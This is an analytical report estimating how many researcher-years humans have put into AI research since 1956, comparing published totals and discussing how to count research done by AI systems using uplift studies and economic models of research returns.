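A reasonable estimate from these figures is that companies' AI staff grew by 20 to 30% a year from 2012 to 2022. The number of conference authors grew more slowly, but it includes academics. OpenAI's staff grew faster, but from almost nothing. Since early 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have more than doubled their staff each year on average, but growth has been slower at Google DeepMind and in the rest of the industry. The number of advertisements for AI developers fell in 2023, when overall demand for technical staff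 was weak, but their share of all advertisements has risen again since 2024.

If the number of American AI developers grew by 26% a year to reach 519,000 in March 2026, there were about 20,000 in March 2012 and 206,000 in March 2022. On that assumption, they did about 2.2 million person-years of work over those fourteen years, nearly two-thirds of it in the last four. This total uses the broad definition and is about 150 times the estimate for the American expert-systems industry of the 1980s.

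The middle definition gives a much smaller figure. If AI developers spent a tenth of their time on research into new methods, similar to research's share of the two labs' job advertisements, the total would be about 220,000 researcher-years. It would be 110,000 if they spent a twentieth of their time on it, and 430,000 if they spent a fifth. The lower half of that range is more likely, because most AI developers work for ordinary companies that do little research of this kind.

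## Should research done by AI systems be added to the total?

Staff counts measured research labour well enough while people did all the research. In 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading labs and do a growing share of the research. Anthropic, for example, has reported that its model Mythos led its staff to add eight times as much code to their projects. Staff counts leave out the work done by AI, and there is no standard way to include it.

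### Three accounting rules

Suppose a lab has L full-time researchers. There are at least three ways to count a year of its work.

- **Humans only:** count L researcher-years and treat AI as equipment.
- **Speed-up:** count L × u, where u is how many times as much valuable work the researchers do with AI as they would without it.
- **Human-equivalent time:** count L + H/h, where H is the number of hours people would have needed to do the AI systems' work and h is the number of hours in a working year.

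The table applies these rules to a lab of 1,000 researchers who work 40 hours a week. The speed-ups and AI hours are assumptions.

| Rule | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Speed-up (u = 1.2, 2 or 5) | 1,200 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Human-equivalent time (20, 80 or 400 hours of AI work a week per researcher) | 1,500 | 3,000 | 11,000 |

### Experiments with software developers

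The most careful measurements of u come from METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. In early 2025 it ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's report on a second experiment (METR 2026).

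That experiment began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits needed 4% less. These results correspond to speed-ups of 1.22 times and 1.04 times, but both confidence intervals are consistent with no effect.

METR thinks the true speed-up was higher. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for this, using values chosen to favour a large effect, and still found a speed-up of only about 20%.

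Both experiments are too old to show what the models of late 2026 can do. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make the same model-training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models that METR assigned at random. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up is not an estimate of u, because nobody in the pilot worked without AI.

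Surveys give higher figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI had helped them. The median answers were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording, and three times as fast. These answers may well be too high. Participants in the 2025 experiment had overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

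### Tests of AI working alone

In July 2026, METR compared AI agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR defined a model's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people and the model achieve the same improvement. The model achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR used an AI model's estimates and interviews with two leading contributors to calculate that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. It then let six models work alone on a version from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run on the models and their experiments. Two models made no real improvement. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, achieved about 1.5% and had an expenditure horizon of $3,300. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300.

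The horizons depend heavily on what people's work costs. If a 1% improvement by people cost only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120; if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far contributed little to this contest. Both companies have since released stronger models, and the study did not test people and AI working together.

Newer models do much better on work that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The same METR report was less favourable about tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom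 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the NanoGPT study, the contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 good enough to adopt. But most were small changes to settings, which the maintainer thought would be less useful for other models. An hour of AI research is therefore hard to equate with an hour of a good researcher's time, even when the AI produces as much text or code.

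### Faster progress at Anthropic

The highest estimates of AI's contribution come from inside one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

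The estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

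The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to calculate that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives about the same result. But 1.7 is not the u of the speed-up rule. Lifland and colleagues point out that speeding up all progress by a factor of 1.7 takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power.

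Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much research labour must increase to double the pace of AI progress. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power stays the same, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

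Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that working about five times as fast would be enough to double progress. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers work faster would also buy them more computing power for experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling progress then takes 3.5 times the labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice the labour if computing power also doubles.

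Speed-ups are also hard to convert into researcher-years, because making one person ten times as fast is worth more than hiring nine colleagues, who have to coordinate and may duplicate one another's work. In the AI Futures Project's model, a gain in speed is the square root of the equivalent gain in the number of workers, according to the online discussion *Suppose uplift at the start of 2026 was 1.6x*. A lab of 1,000 people working five times as fast would then match one of 25,000 working at normal speed. The same evidence about Anthropic could therefore make 1,000 researchers count as 1,700, 5,000 or 25,000, depending on what "speed-up" means.

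### Why human-equivalent time can overstate effort

Counting human-equivalent time avoids having to choose a speed-up, but it includes work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent for an interactive chart of some data. The chart would have taken 80 hours to build by hand, and it saves the researcher one hour. The human-equivalent count rises by 80 hours, though without AI the researcher would have spent the extra hour and done without the chart.

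METR (2026) states the general relationship as

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The gain from AI can be measured on the old tasks, which people would have done without it, or on the new tasks, which they choose once they have it. Measuring it on the old tasks misses the benefit of switching to work that AI makes easier. A human-equivalent count measures it on the new tasks, which assumes that people would have done all of them by hand. The answers to METR's survey fit this pattern, with a median gain of 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in value.

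Repetition inflates the count further. In the NanoGPT study, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them with small changes to the same few settings. If each version would have taken a person an hour, the versions would add 650 hours to the count. Human contributors needed about 16 hours for the 1% improvement that GPT-5.5 achieved, so 650 hours would be about 40 times too high.

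Computing power limits how much the extra work can achieve. METR found that experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, though it thought its agents used their chips inefficiently. In Tadepalli's model, ten times the labour with the same computing power gives only 3.5 times the software progress. A headcount includes human researchers in full, even though they may also have to wait for chips. But salaries discourage a lab from hiring people whose ideas it cannot test, while an extra agent may cost so little that the lab runs it anyway.

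The count could also grow implausibly fast. If a lab's agents completed the same number of tasks each year, but the tasks lengthened at the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured, human-equivalent time would rise tenfold in a year.

### What a humans-only count misses

Leaving AI out gives a stable number, but one that can fall even when research hasn't slowed. If the lab of 1,000 dismissed half its researchers and AI made up for all their work, a humans-only count would fall by half. If the lab then replaced the other 500, the count would be zero, however fast its research was going. This is no longer a remote possibility, since the AI Futures Project's update reports that all its authors expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

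AI could be letting the same number of researchers get far more done. In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 for March 2025 and by 2 for March 2026. If those answers were right, a lab with a constant staff increased its effective effort by about 54% in a year. A forecaster who measures the effort to build AGI in human researcher-years would miss that increase.

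### Compilers and software libraries

Researchers had labour-saving tools long before AI agents. Compilers, which translate programs into instructions a machine can run, saved programmers much tedious work from the 1950s on. Later, software libraries let researchers train neural networks without working out the calculus by hand, but nobody added researcher-years to the total for compilers or for these libraries.

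Counting the human-equivalent time of every tool would make the total meaningless. A computer can do a billion multiplications in less than a second, while a person doing one a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need more than 9,000 years.

A more sensible test is whether a tool does work that would count as research if a person did it. Compilers mostly fail, because translating a finished program into machine code is support work. Libraries partly pass, because researchers used to do some of that mathematics themselves. Programs that automatically try hundreds of settings for a neural network also partly pass, and much of GPT-5.5's work in the speedrun was this kind of search. Counting an agent's search as research but not the older programs' searches would be inconsistent. The case for counting an agent's work is stronger when it decides which question to study and designs the experiment.

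The speed-up rule must also be applied consistently. If better tools had made researchers just 2% more productive each year since 1956, by 2024 they would have been 3.8 times as productive, a larger gain than most respondents in METR's survey attributed to AI. A count that corrects for AI but not for earlier tools therefore exaggerates the break in the trend between 2022 and 2026. Correcting for all tools also requires choosing a base year. With the same 2% annual gain, the total for a field growing by 11.8% a year would be about 15% lower than a plain sum if measured in researcher-years with 2024's tools, but more than three times the plain sum if measured in researcher-years with 1956's tools.

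No one has measured the effect of tools on research over the seventy years, so it is best to count only human research in the main series, show AI's contribution separately, and state the speed-up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the company's use of agents relative to its labour costs, and similar records from other labs would help.

So far, the correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the human total. Multiplying the 344,000 researcher-years in the worked example for 2024 by 1.7 would add about 240,000 for one year, or 6% of the main estimate of 4.1 million. Multiplying by 3, the median speedup in the survey, would add 17%. Both figures are generous for 2026, because few researchers outside the leading labs have access to models as strong as Anthropic's internal ones.

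## What totals have been published, and why do they differ?

Few people have tried to add up all the human work that has gone into AI research. The most explicit attempt is a pair of models that niplav, a writer on the forum LessWrong, posted in February 2025. Economists who study how research turns into technical progress also need figures for AI research effort, but they mostly use its growth rate rather than a total.

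### niplav's two models

niplav wanted to know how much the failure to find anything cleverer than deep learning counts as evidence that nothing cleverer exists. The answer depends on how hard people have looked. niplav wrote the first model by hand in Squiggle, a programming language for estimates that works with ranges instead of single numbers. It gave 380,000 to 6.3 million person-years, with a mean of 1.5 million. niplav then had AI tools revise it, mainly to add separate growth rates for the AI winters. The revised model gave 150,000 to 5.4 million, with a mean of 1.7 million.

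The revision raised the mean slightly but lowered the typical result by two-fifths, as measured by the geometric midpoint of the range (the square root of the low end times the high end), which fell from about 1.5 million to 0.9 million.

Both models were entries in the *usd300 fermi model competition*, a contest for quick, rough estimates. Its organisers said they cared more about new approaches than exhaustive research, and that 20 minutes' work could win. Understandably for such a contest, niplav cited no data for any of the growth rates, so the accuracy of the result depends on niplav's guesses.

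### Recomputing the revised model

The code takes 10 to 12 participants at Dartmouth and multiplies them by 4 to 5, without explaining why, to get about 40 to 60 researchers in 1956. Their number grows by 8 to 15% a year in ordinary periods, by between −5% and +10% in two winters (1974–1980 and 1987–1993), and by 15 to 40% from 2012. The number of researchers in 2025 is then

L(2025) = N × a⁴⁴ × w¹² × m¹³

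where N is the starting number and a, w and m are the yearly growth factors for the 44 ordinary years, the 12 winter years and the 13 years since 2012.

According to the *Squiggle Functions Reference*, "1.15 to 1.4" creates a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval between those numbers, so its median is their geometric mean. The medians give 49 people in 1956 and growth of 11.4% in ordinary years, 2.2% in AI winters and 26.9% since 2012. The table shows the results for the existing code and for a corrected version.

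| Year | Researchers, as coded | Researchers, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 49 | 49 |
| 1974 | 344 | 344 |
| 1987 | 839 | 839 |
| 1993 | 958 | 958 |
| 1994 | 1,790 | 1,070 |
| 2011 | 11,300 | 6,740 |
| 2012 | 7,510 | 7,510 |
| 2025 | 166,000 | 166,000 |
| Total, 1956–2025 | 864,000 | 826,000 |

The correction concerns the years from 1994 to 2011, when the code applies ordinary growth to all the time since 1980, as if the second AI winter had never happened. From 2012 it includes the winter again. The estimated number of researchers therefore jumps by 87% in 1994 and falls by a third in 2012, just as the deep-learning boom begins. The mistake adds only about 5% to the total, because 91% of the corrected total comes from 2012 onwards.

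The code contains three tests, but none compares 2011 with 2012. One checks that there were fewer researchers in 1975 than in 1973, and it fails because the code estimates 14% more in 1975. The winter starts only in 1974, and the median winter still has slight growth. The contest used an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge. Its reviews pointed out that the growth rates had no sources, but none mentioned the drop in 2012, and one gave the entry 9 out of 10 for logical consistency.

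### Why the mean is twice the midpoint

The published mean of 1.7 million is about twice the 864,000 calculated from the medians. The gap comes from compounding. Carrying the full distributions through the formula also gives about 1.7 million, which rules out the coding error as the cause.

Growth of 15% a year for thirteen years multiplies the number of researchers by 6, and growth of 40% a year multiplies it by 79. The mean of those two results is 43, but growth at the median rate of 26.9% multiplies the number by only 22. Fast growth raises the result above the median by far more than slow growth lowers it, so a few very high results pull up the mean. The median is therefore a better measure of a typical result from this model.

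The growth rate before 2012 affects the total even more than the rate since, although the years before 2012 contribute little to the total themselves. Growth at 15% instead of 8% over 44 ordinary years makes the 2012 workforce 16 times as large, and every later year starts from that base. Varying the growth rate after 2012 from 15 to 40% changes the 2025 workforce by a factor of 13, and varying the winter rates changes it by a factor of almost six.

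niplav also asked for less uncertainty in the early years and near the present. The code tries to do this with a separate error term, but the term is so small that it never changes the number of researchers by more than about 1.5%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the growth rates, which makes it largest for the most recent year. By the same formula, the 90% interval for 2025 alone runs from about 21,000 to 1.3 million researchers. The low end is hard to believe, because between 31,000 and 52,000 different people probably submitted papers to a single conference, ICLR, for its 2026 meeting.

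The total is proportional to the starting number of people, so starting with the 20 on Ray Solomonoff's list instead of 49 would reduce the corrected total to about 340,000.

### How the model compares with the records

The earlier estimates from budgets, memberships, doctorates and publications provide a rough check on niplav's numbers. They mostly measure full-time effort, whereas niplav counted people and credited each with a full year of work.

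| Year | Researchers in the corrected model | Earlier estimate, in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 130 | Below about 140 worldwide (budgets) |
| 1978 | 376 | About 620 in the United States (memberships) |
| 1988 | 858 | About 1,060 paid for by the US government, without Strategic Computing (budgets) |
| 1995 | 1,190 | About 1,600 at US universities (doctorates) |
| 2024 | 131,000 | 24,000 (doctorates) to 344,000 (publications) |

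The model fits the 1960s but is too low from the 1970s to the 1990s, when its figure for the whole world is below the estimates for the United States alone. SIGART also had four times as many members as the model has researchers in 1973, and nine times as many in 1978, though many members did little or no research.

The number of authors provides another check on the corrected total, which is about 88,000 person-years up to the end of 2013. The database that Muehlhauser and Sinick used listed 260,000 people who had published on AI by about then, so the total comes to an average of four months each. That is possible if most of them wrote one paper and left, but it would be a low average for a group that includes people who spent their whole careers in the field.

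The model's estimate is too low, probably mainly because it assumes slow growth during the AI winters. In its median case, the workforce grows by 14% in each six-year winter. But the number of papers under the AI heading more than doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, a period that includes both winters. If the workforce had grown at the ordinary rate throughout, it would have reached 21,000 in 2012 instead of 7,500, and the total would be 2.3 million instead of 826,000. The two guesses about growth during the winters therefore reduce the total by almost two-thirds.

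The median growth rate of 26.9% after 2012 may be wrong in the other direction. It is close to the growth in American job advertisements for AI developers, but AI publications, which leave out much company research, grew by only about 9% a year. At 9%, the corrected total would be about 270,000.

### Research effort in economic models

Economists often describe technical progress with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

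(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of a program, and I is the research effort. A positive β means further improvements get harder to find, while λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. The returns to research are the ratio r = λ/β. If technology and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort.

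The ratio r matters for forecasts of automated research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that if AI did all the research on its own software and computing power stayed fixed, progress in this model would speed up without limit when r is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1. Measuring r from past progress requires a series for I, but not a total since 1956, because only the growth rate of I enters the ratio.

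*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used the OpenAlex database to count how many different people had written papers in four areas of software. It reported r as a simple ratio of growth rates, and also gave the doubling time of efficiency. Together, these imply how fast the number of authors grew.

| Area | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Implied growth in authors per year |
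|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision with deep learning | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% |
| Programs that test whether logical formulas can be true | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% |

Growth of 89% a year for a decade is an almost 600-fold increase. The increase is this large because Erdil and colleagues counted only papers tagged with both computer vision and deep learning, and there were few of them in 2012. Many of the people who later wrote such papers had presumably already worked on vision with other methods. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures of a new field can grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base.

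This choice makes a large difference to a running total. If effort has grown steadily by 89% a year, all past effort equals 1.6 years of work by the present workforce. At 8.8%, the growth rate of AI publications in OpenAlex, it equals about 12 years.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill tried two measures of research effort for language models. The first was the number of papers on using deep learning to process language. This count misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which came largely from computer vision. The second combined OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, with its spending on computing, which grew about 3.7-fold. This measure leaves out academic research that OpenAI used.

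With the second measure, Ho and Whitfill's figures give an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold. They point out that adding academic researchers would make effort grow more slowly, and so raise r. Counting only people, and not computing power, would give an r of 1.3 with OpenAI's staff and 4.6 with niplav's growth rate since 2012, assuming the same software progress in both cases.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, defines r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. To estimate r for algorithms of all kinds, Forethought needed to know how fast cumulative research effort had grown. It used American programming jobs, which rose about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees, which rose 20- to 25-fold. These imply growth of about 7% a year.

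The numbers of jobs and degrees can stand in for cumulative effort only if the workforce has grown steadily for a long time. When growth speeds up, the running total at first grows more slowly than the workforce. In the corrected version of niplav's model, the number of researchers rises by 27% between 2012 and 2013, but the running total by only 12%.

Forethought also estimates that "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of people worldwide were doing research on AI software in 2025, the vast majority of them not working to improve the most capable systems. If "hundreds of thousands" means 200,000 to 500,000 people, and all past effort equals 5 to 12 years of their work, the total would be 1 to 6 million person-years. Forethought itself published no total; this range is calculated from its headcount.

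### Can technical progress show which measure is right?

Erdil and colleagues tried to choose the measure of research effort that best explains how fast technology improved, but they found that the data were usually too weak to do so.

Erdil and colleagues failed most clearly with figures for the whole American economy, which came from Bloom and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a typical wage, much like the conversion of government AI budgets into researcher-years. That number grew by 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014, while productivity grew by 1.41%. Both rose so smoothly that the 67 years of data are only about as useful for separating β from λ as three independent years would be. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

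Linking research effort to progress worked better for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record every improvement. The measure of effort was the number of tests run on proposed changes, which grew by 23% a year. This measure helped explain the program's progress, but it counts computer tests, not people. No comparable record exists for AI as a whole, so we can't use AI's progress to determine how many people worked on it.

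The Stockfish result also raises the question of whether researcher-years should simply be added up. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 0.39, so doubling the effort at a given time speeds up progress by only 31%. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of automated researchers may be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results. If the Stockfish λ applied to people in AI, each year's workforce would have to be raised to the power 0.39 before adding. The share of effort since 2012 in niplav's corrected model would then fall from 91% to about 54%. One chess program is weak evidence for that exact figure, but a plain sum probably gives recent years too much weight as a measure of progress, even if it counts the work correctly.

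### The estimates side by side

The table includes two totals worked out earlier from publications and job advertisements, because so few published ones exist.

| Estimate | Who is counted | Start | Method | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| niplav, first model | AI researchers, undefined | About 1950 | Assumed growth | Mean of 1.5 million person-years | 380,000–6.3 million |
| niplav, revised model | AI researchers, undefined | 1956 | Assumed growth from about 49 people | Mean of 1.7 million; median case 826,000 when corrected | 150,000–5.4 million |
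| Publication-based example | Researchers under the middle definition | 1965 | Papers, with assumptions about authors and time | 4.1 million researcher-years up to 2024 | 0.9–15 million |
| American AI developers | Developers under the broad definition | 2012 | Job advertisements, with steady growth | 2.2 million person-years up to March 2026 | None |
| Forethought | People researching AI software | None | Rough judgement | Perhaps hundreds of thousands at work in 2025; no total | None |
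| Erdil and colleagues | Authors in four areas of software | 1997–2015, depending on the area | Author counts | Growth only | 8–89% a year |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI staff | 2022 | Company headcounts | Growth only | About 130% a year |

### Definition, level and growth

People can disagree about the total because they count different kinds of work, or because they disagree about how many people do that work now or how that number has changed over time. Some of these disagreements are much larger than others.

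Definitions alone can change a total tenfold. For American AI developers, the broad definition gives 2.2 million person-years and the middle one gives about 220,000. niplav's code includes no definition of an AI researcher, so readers can't tell which of these figures its result should match.

The current level of research is just as uncertain, even when the definition stays the same. For 2024, the estimate based on doctorates and the estimate based on publications differ by a factor of 14.

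Once the present level is fixed, past growth has less effect on the total. The total up to 2024 is 5 times the 2024 workforce in niplav's corrected model and 12 times in the publication-based example, a 2.4-fold difference. Overall growth from 1965 to 2024 was similar, at about 1,000-fold for niplav's workforce and 720-fold for the number of papers. The totals differ because papers grew fastest before 1995, while niplav put the fastest growth after 2012, so niplav's model has less work in the earlier decades.

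The publication-based total of 4.1 million is 6.2 times niplav's corrected total of 660,000 up to 2024. A factor of 2.6 comes from the difference in the number of researchers in 2024, and the remaining factor of 2.4 comes from the difference in the timing of growth. If niplav's researchers spent only 40% of their time on AI research, as the publication-based example assumes, the gap would widen to almost 16 times, because the first factor would increase while the second stayed the same.

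niplav's range is so wide partly because the calculation starts in 1956 and works forward, so any error in a growth rate compounds for up to 69 years. One could instead start from the number of researchers in 2025 and work backwards with the same growth rates. Setting all the rates to their low ends gives a total of 9.3 times the 2025 workforce, and setting them all to their high ends gives 3.6 times. That is a 2.6-fold range, compared with a 36-fold range for niplav's published result. Working backwards does not remove the uncertainty about how many researchers there are now, but a survey of today's researchers could reduce that, whereas nobody can survey the researchers of 1965.

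## What range does the evidence support?

No published total comes with the record behind each period's figure. The calculation below gives that record for six periods. It is illustrative arithmetic based on the earlier estimates, not a published result, and it counts only human work and includes all of 2026.

### Adding up the middle definition

The table covers research on AI methods under any name. It shows a low and a high figure for the average workforce in each period, in full-time equivalents, and the result of multiplying each figure by the number of years in the period.

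| Period | Years | Average workforce | Researcher-years | Basis of low figure | Basis of high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–73 | 18 | 70–570 | 1,260–10,260 | ARPA budgets | Papers |
| 1974–86 | 13 | 600–4,300 | 7,800–55,900 | SIGART membership | Papers |
| 1987–99 | 13 | 3,500–24,000 | 45,500–312,000 | Doctorates | Papers |
| 2000–11 | 12 | 7,000–74,000 | 84,000–888,000 | Doctorates | Papers |
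| 2012–22 | 11 | 22,000–210,000 | 242,000–2,310,000 | Doctorates and 5% of US developers' time | Papers and 20% of US developers' time |
| 2023–26 | 4 | 40,000–440,000 | 160,000–1,760,000 | Doctorates and 5% of US developers' time | Papers and 20% of US developers' time |
| Total | 71 | | 540,000–5.3 million | | |

The high figures are based on 1.3 researcher-years per paper in every year, the ratio from the worked example for 2024. They also rely on extending the chained growth rates back to 1956, and forward to 2026 because AI tools have made the latest paper counts unreliable. The low figures for 1987 to 2011 are American effort multiplied by 2.9, the factor used in the earlier estimate from doctorates to cover 15 countries. The low figures for later years also include an allowance for China.

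The low figures are probably too low, because the first two cover only American work and the later ones rely on doctorates. Only 42% of the American AI authors and inventors that Stanford HAI describes for 2025 had a doctorate.

The high figures for early periods look too high. An average of 24,000 full-time researchers in 1987–99 would exceed AAAI's membership, which was at most about 18,000 in 1987 and included many people who did no research. The low figure for 2000–11, 7,000, is close to the number of members Muehlhauser and Sinick found in one specialist society in 2014, the Computational Intelligence Society of the IEEE, an engineering association.

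Three newer counts help check the figures for 2023–26. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) used online profiles to study over 1.6 million technical AI professionals outside China. In Germany, 17,000 of about 117,000 were AI researchers and engineers, while the rest were software and data specialists or people with some AI skills. If the share were the same across all 1.6 million, there would be about 230,000 AI researchers and engineers, or 330,000 with an allowance for China. If those 330,000 spent 40% of their time on new methods, they would contribute about 130,000 researcher-years a year.

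*Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists* (Peng) cites a study of high-impact AI papers that covered nearly 200,000 researchers. If they were all active at once and spent 60% of their time on AI research, that would be about 120,000 researcher-years a year. The third count covers only China, where *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports 30,000 active AI researchers. If China has 29% of the world's AI researchers, there are about 103,000 worldwide, and the same 60% gives about 62,000 researcher-years a year.

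All three results are well below 440,000. The last two leave out many people, because one covers only people who wrote influential papers and the other comes from a database that counts far fewer AI papers than most others do. Still, a figure between 100,000 and 200,000 researcher-years a year seems more likely than one near either end of the range.

### The narrow and broad definitions

Muehlhauser and Sinick's publication shares suggest that, until 2011, the narrow definition (research called AI at the time) covered about half as much work as the middle one. That fraction must have risen since, because machine learning is now widely called AI. The table uses 70% for 2012–22 and 90% for 2023–26, but both figures are guesses.

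| Period | Narrow | Basis | Broad | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–73 | 35–285 | Half of middle | 140–1,140 | Twice middle |
| 1974–86 | 300–2,150 | Half of middle | 1,200–8,600 | Twice middle |
| 1987–99 | 1,750–12,000 | Half of middle | 7,000–48,000 | Twice middle |
| 2000–11 | 3,500–37,000 | Half of middle | 14,000–148,000 | Twice middle |
| 2012–22 | 15,400–147,000 | 70% of middle | 100,000–480,000 | US job advertisements; online profiles, scaled back |
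| 2023–26 | 36,000–396,000 | 90% of middle | 400,000–2,200,000 | US job advertisements; online profiles |
| Total researcher-years | 380,000–3.8 million | | 3.0–17 million | |

Before 2012, the figures for the broad definition are double those for the middle one, because a small sample of papers suggested that applications roughly double the effort. Estimates for the expert-systems industry fit this assumption. Spreading half of its 14,500 researcher-years over 1974–86 gives about 560 a year, close to the 600 in the low case of the middle definition.

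From 2012, the low broad figures are the estimates based on doctorates plus American AI developers. The high figure for 2023–26 is Interface's 1.6 million plus 40% to include China, and the high figure for 2012–22 is that total projected backward at the growth rate of American developers. Both the low and high figures are probably too high because they count software staff as if they worked on AI full time. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita even include project managers who contribute directly to developing AI systems.

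Publication databases also differ widely. Ellis gives 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024, while Stanford HAI counts 258,000. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* gives 273,900 for China alone. This figure comes from a report on the use of AI in science, so it may include many papers from other fields. At 1.3 researcher-years per paper, Ellis's count implies about 80,000 researcher-years in 2024, which is within the range for the narrow definition.

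### Which inputs matter most

To let us change one input at a time, the central case uses the geometric midpoint of each range under the middle definition. This gives average workforces of 200, 1,600, 9,200, 23,000, 68,000 and 133,000. Over their respective periods, these add up to 1.7 million researcher-years. niplav also got a mean of 1.7 million, but by a different method, so the match is a coincidence.

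| Input changed | Lower setting | Higher setting | Total, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Narrow | Broad | 1.2–7.0 |
| Share of time spent on research | Half as much | One and a half times as much | 0.85–2.6 |
| Company developers since 2012 | Half as many | Three times as many | 1.6–2.2 |
| All figures before 2012 | Half | Double | 1.5–2.1 |
| All figures before 1987 | Half | Double | 1.69–1.72 |

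The definition matters most, mainly because so many people build AI products. The share of time matters second most, since it affects every period. Its settings are 20% and 60%, the same values we tried in place of 40% in the worked example for 2024.

Recent company headcounts affect the total less under the middle definition than under the broad one. If American developers spent a tenth of their time on new methods, they would account for about 240,000 of the middle definition's 1.7 million researcher-years. The higher setting triples the number of developers to allow for other countries. Under the broad definition, developers make up most of the total, so an error in their number changes the total by nearly the same percentage.

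The early figures are the least certain, but they have limited influence on the total. About a quarter of the central total comes from before 2012, so doubling every figure from those years would raise the total by about a quarter. In the low case of the broad definition, the pre-2012 share is only about a tenth, so doubling those figures would add about a tenth. The thirty-one years before 1987 contribute 1.4% of the central total, so finding twice as many AI researchers in the 1960s would hardly change it.

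### Why the extremes are too far apart

The totals of 540,000 and 5.3 million are correct only if every period is at the same end of its range, which would be very unlikely if the errors were independent. If each period had a 5% chance that the true workforce was below the low figure, the chance of this happening in all six periods would be 0.05⁶, or about one in 64 million. Some figures would much more likely be too high and others too low, so the errors would partly cancel.

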